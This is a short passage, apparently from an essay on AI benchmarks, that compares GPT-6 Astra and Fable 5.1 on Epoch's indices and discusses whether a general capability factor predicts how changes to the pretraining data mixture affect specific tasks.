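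Leading models have specific strengths of this kind. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index and set a record of 170 on its mathematics index, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Since neither model has much of a general advantage over the other, one can lead on Epoch's tasks and the other on GDPx even if there is a strong general factor.

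Holding model size fixed while changing the data removes the largest source of variation in general performance. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that benchmarks in the same category can respond differently to changes in the data mixture, so an improvement on one may not carry over to closely related tasks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the data that produced the best results on the targeted benchmarks did not produce the best results on the others. A general factor can therefore explain why a larger model is better at nearly everything but still be a poor predictor of how a change in the training mixture will affect particular tasks.
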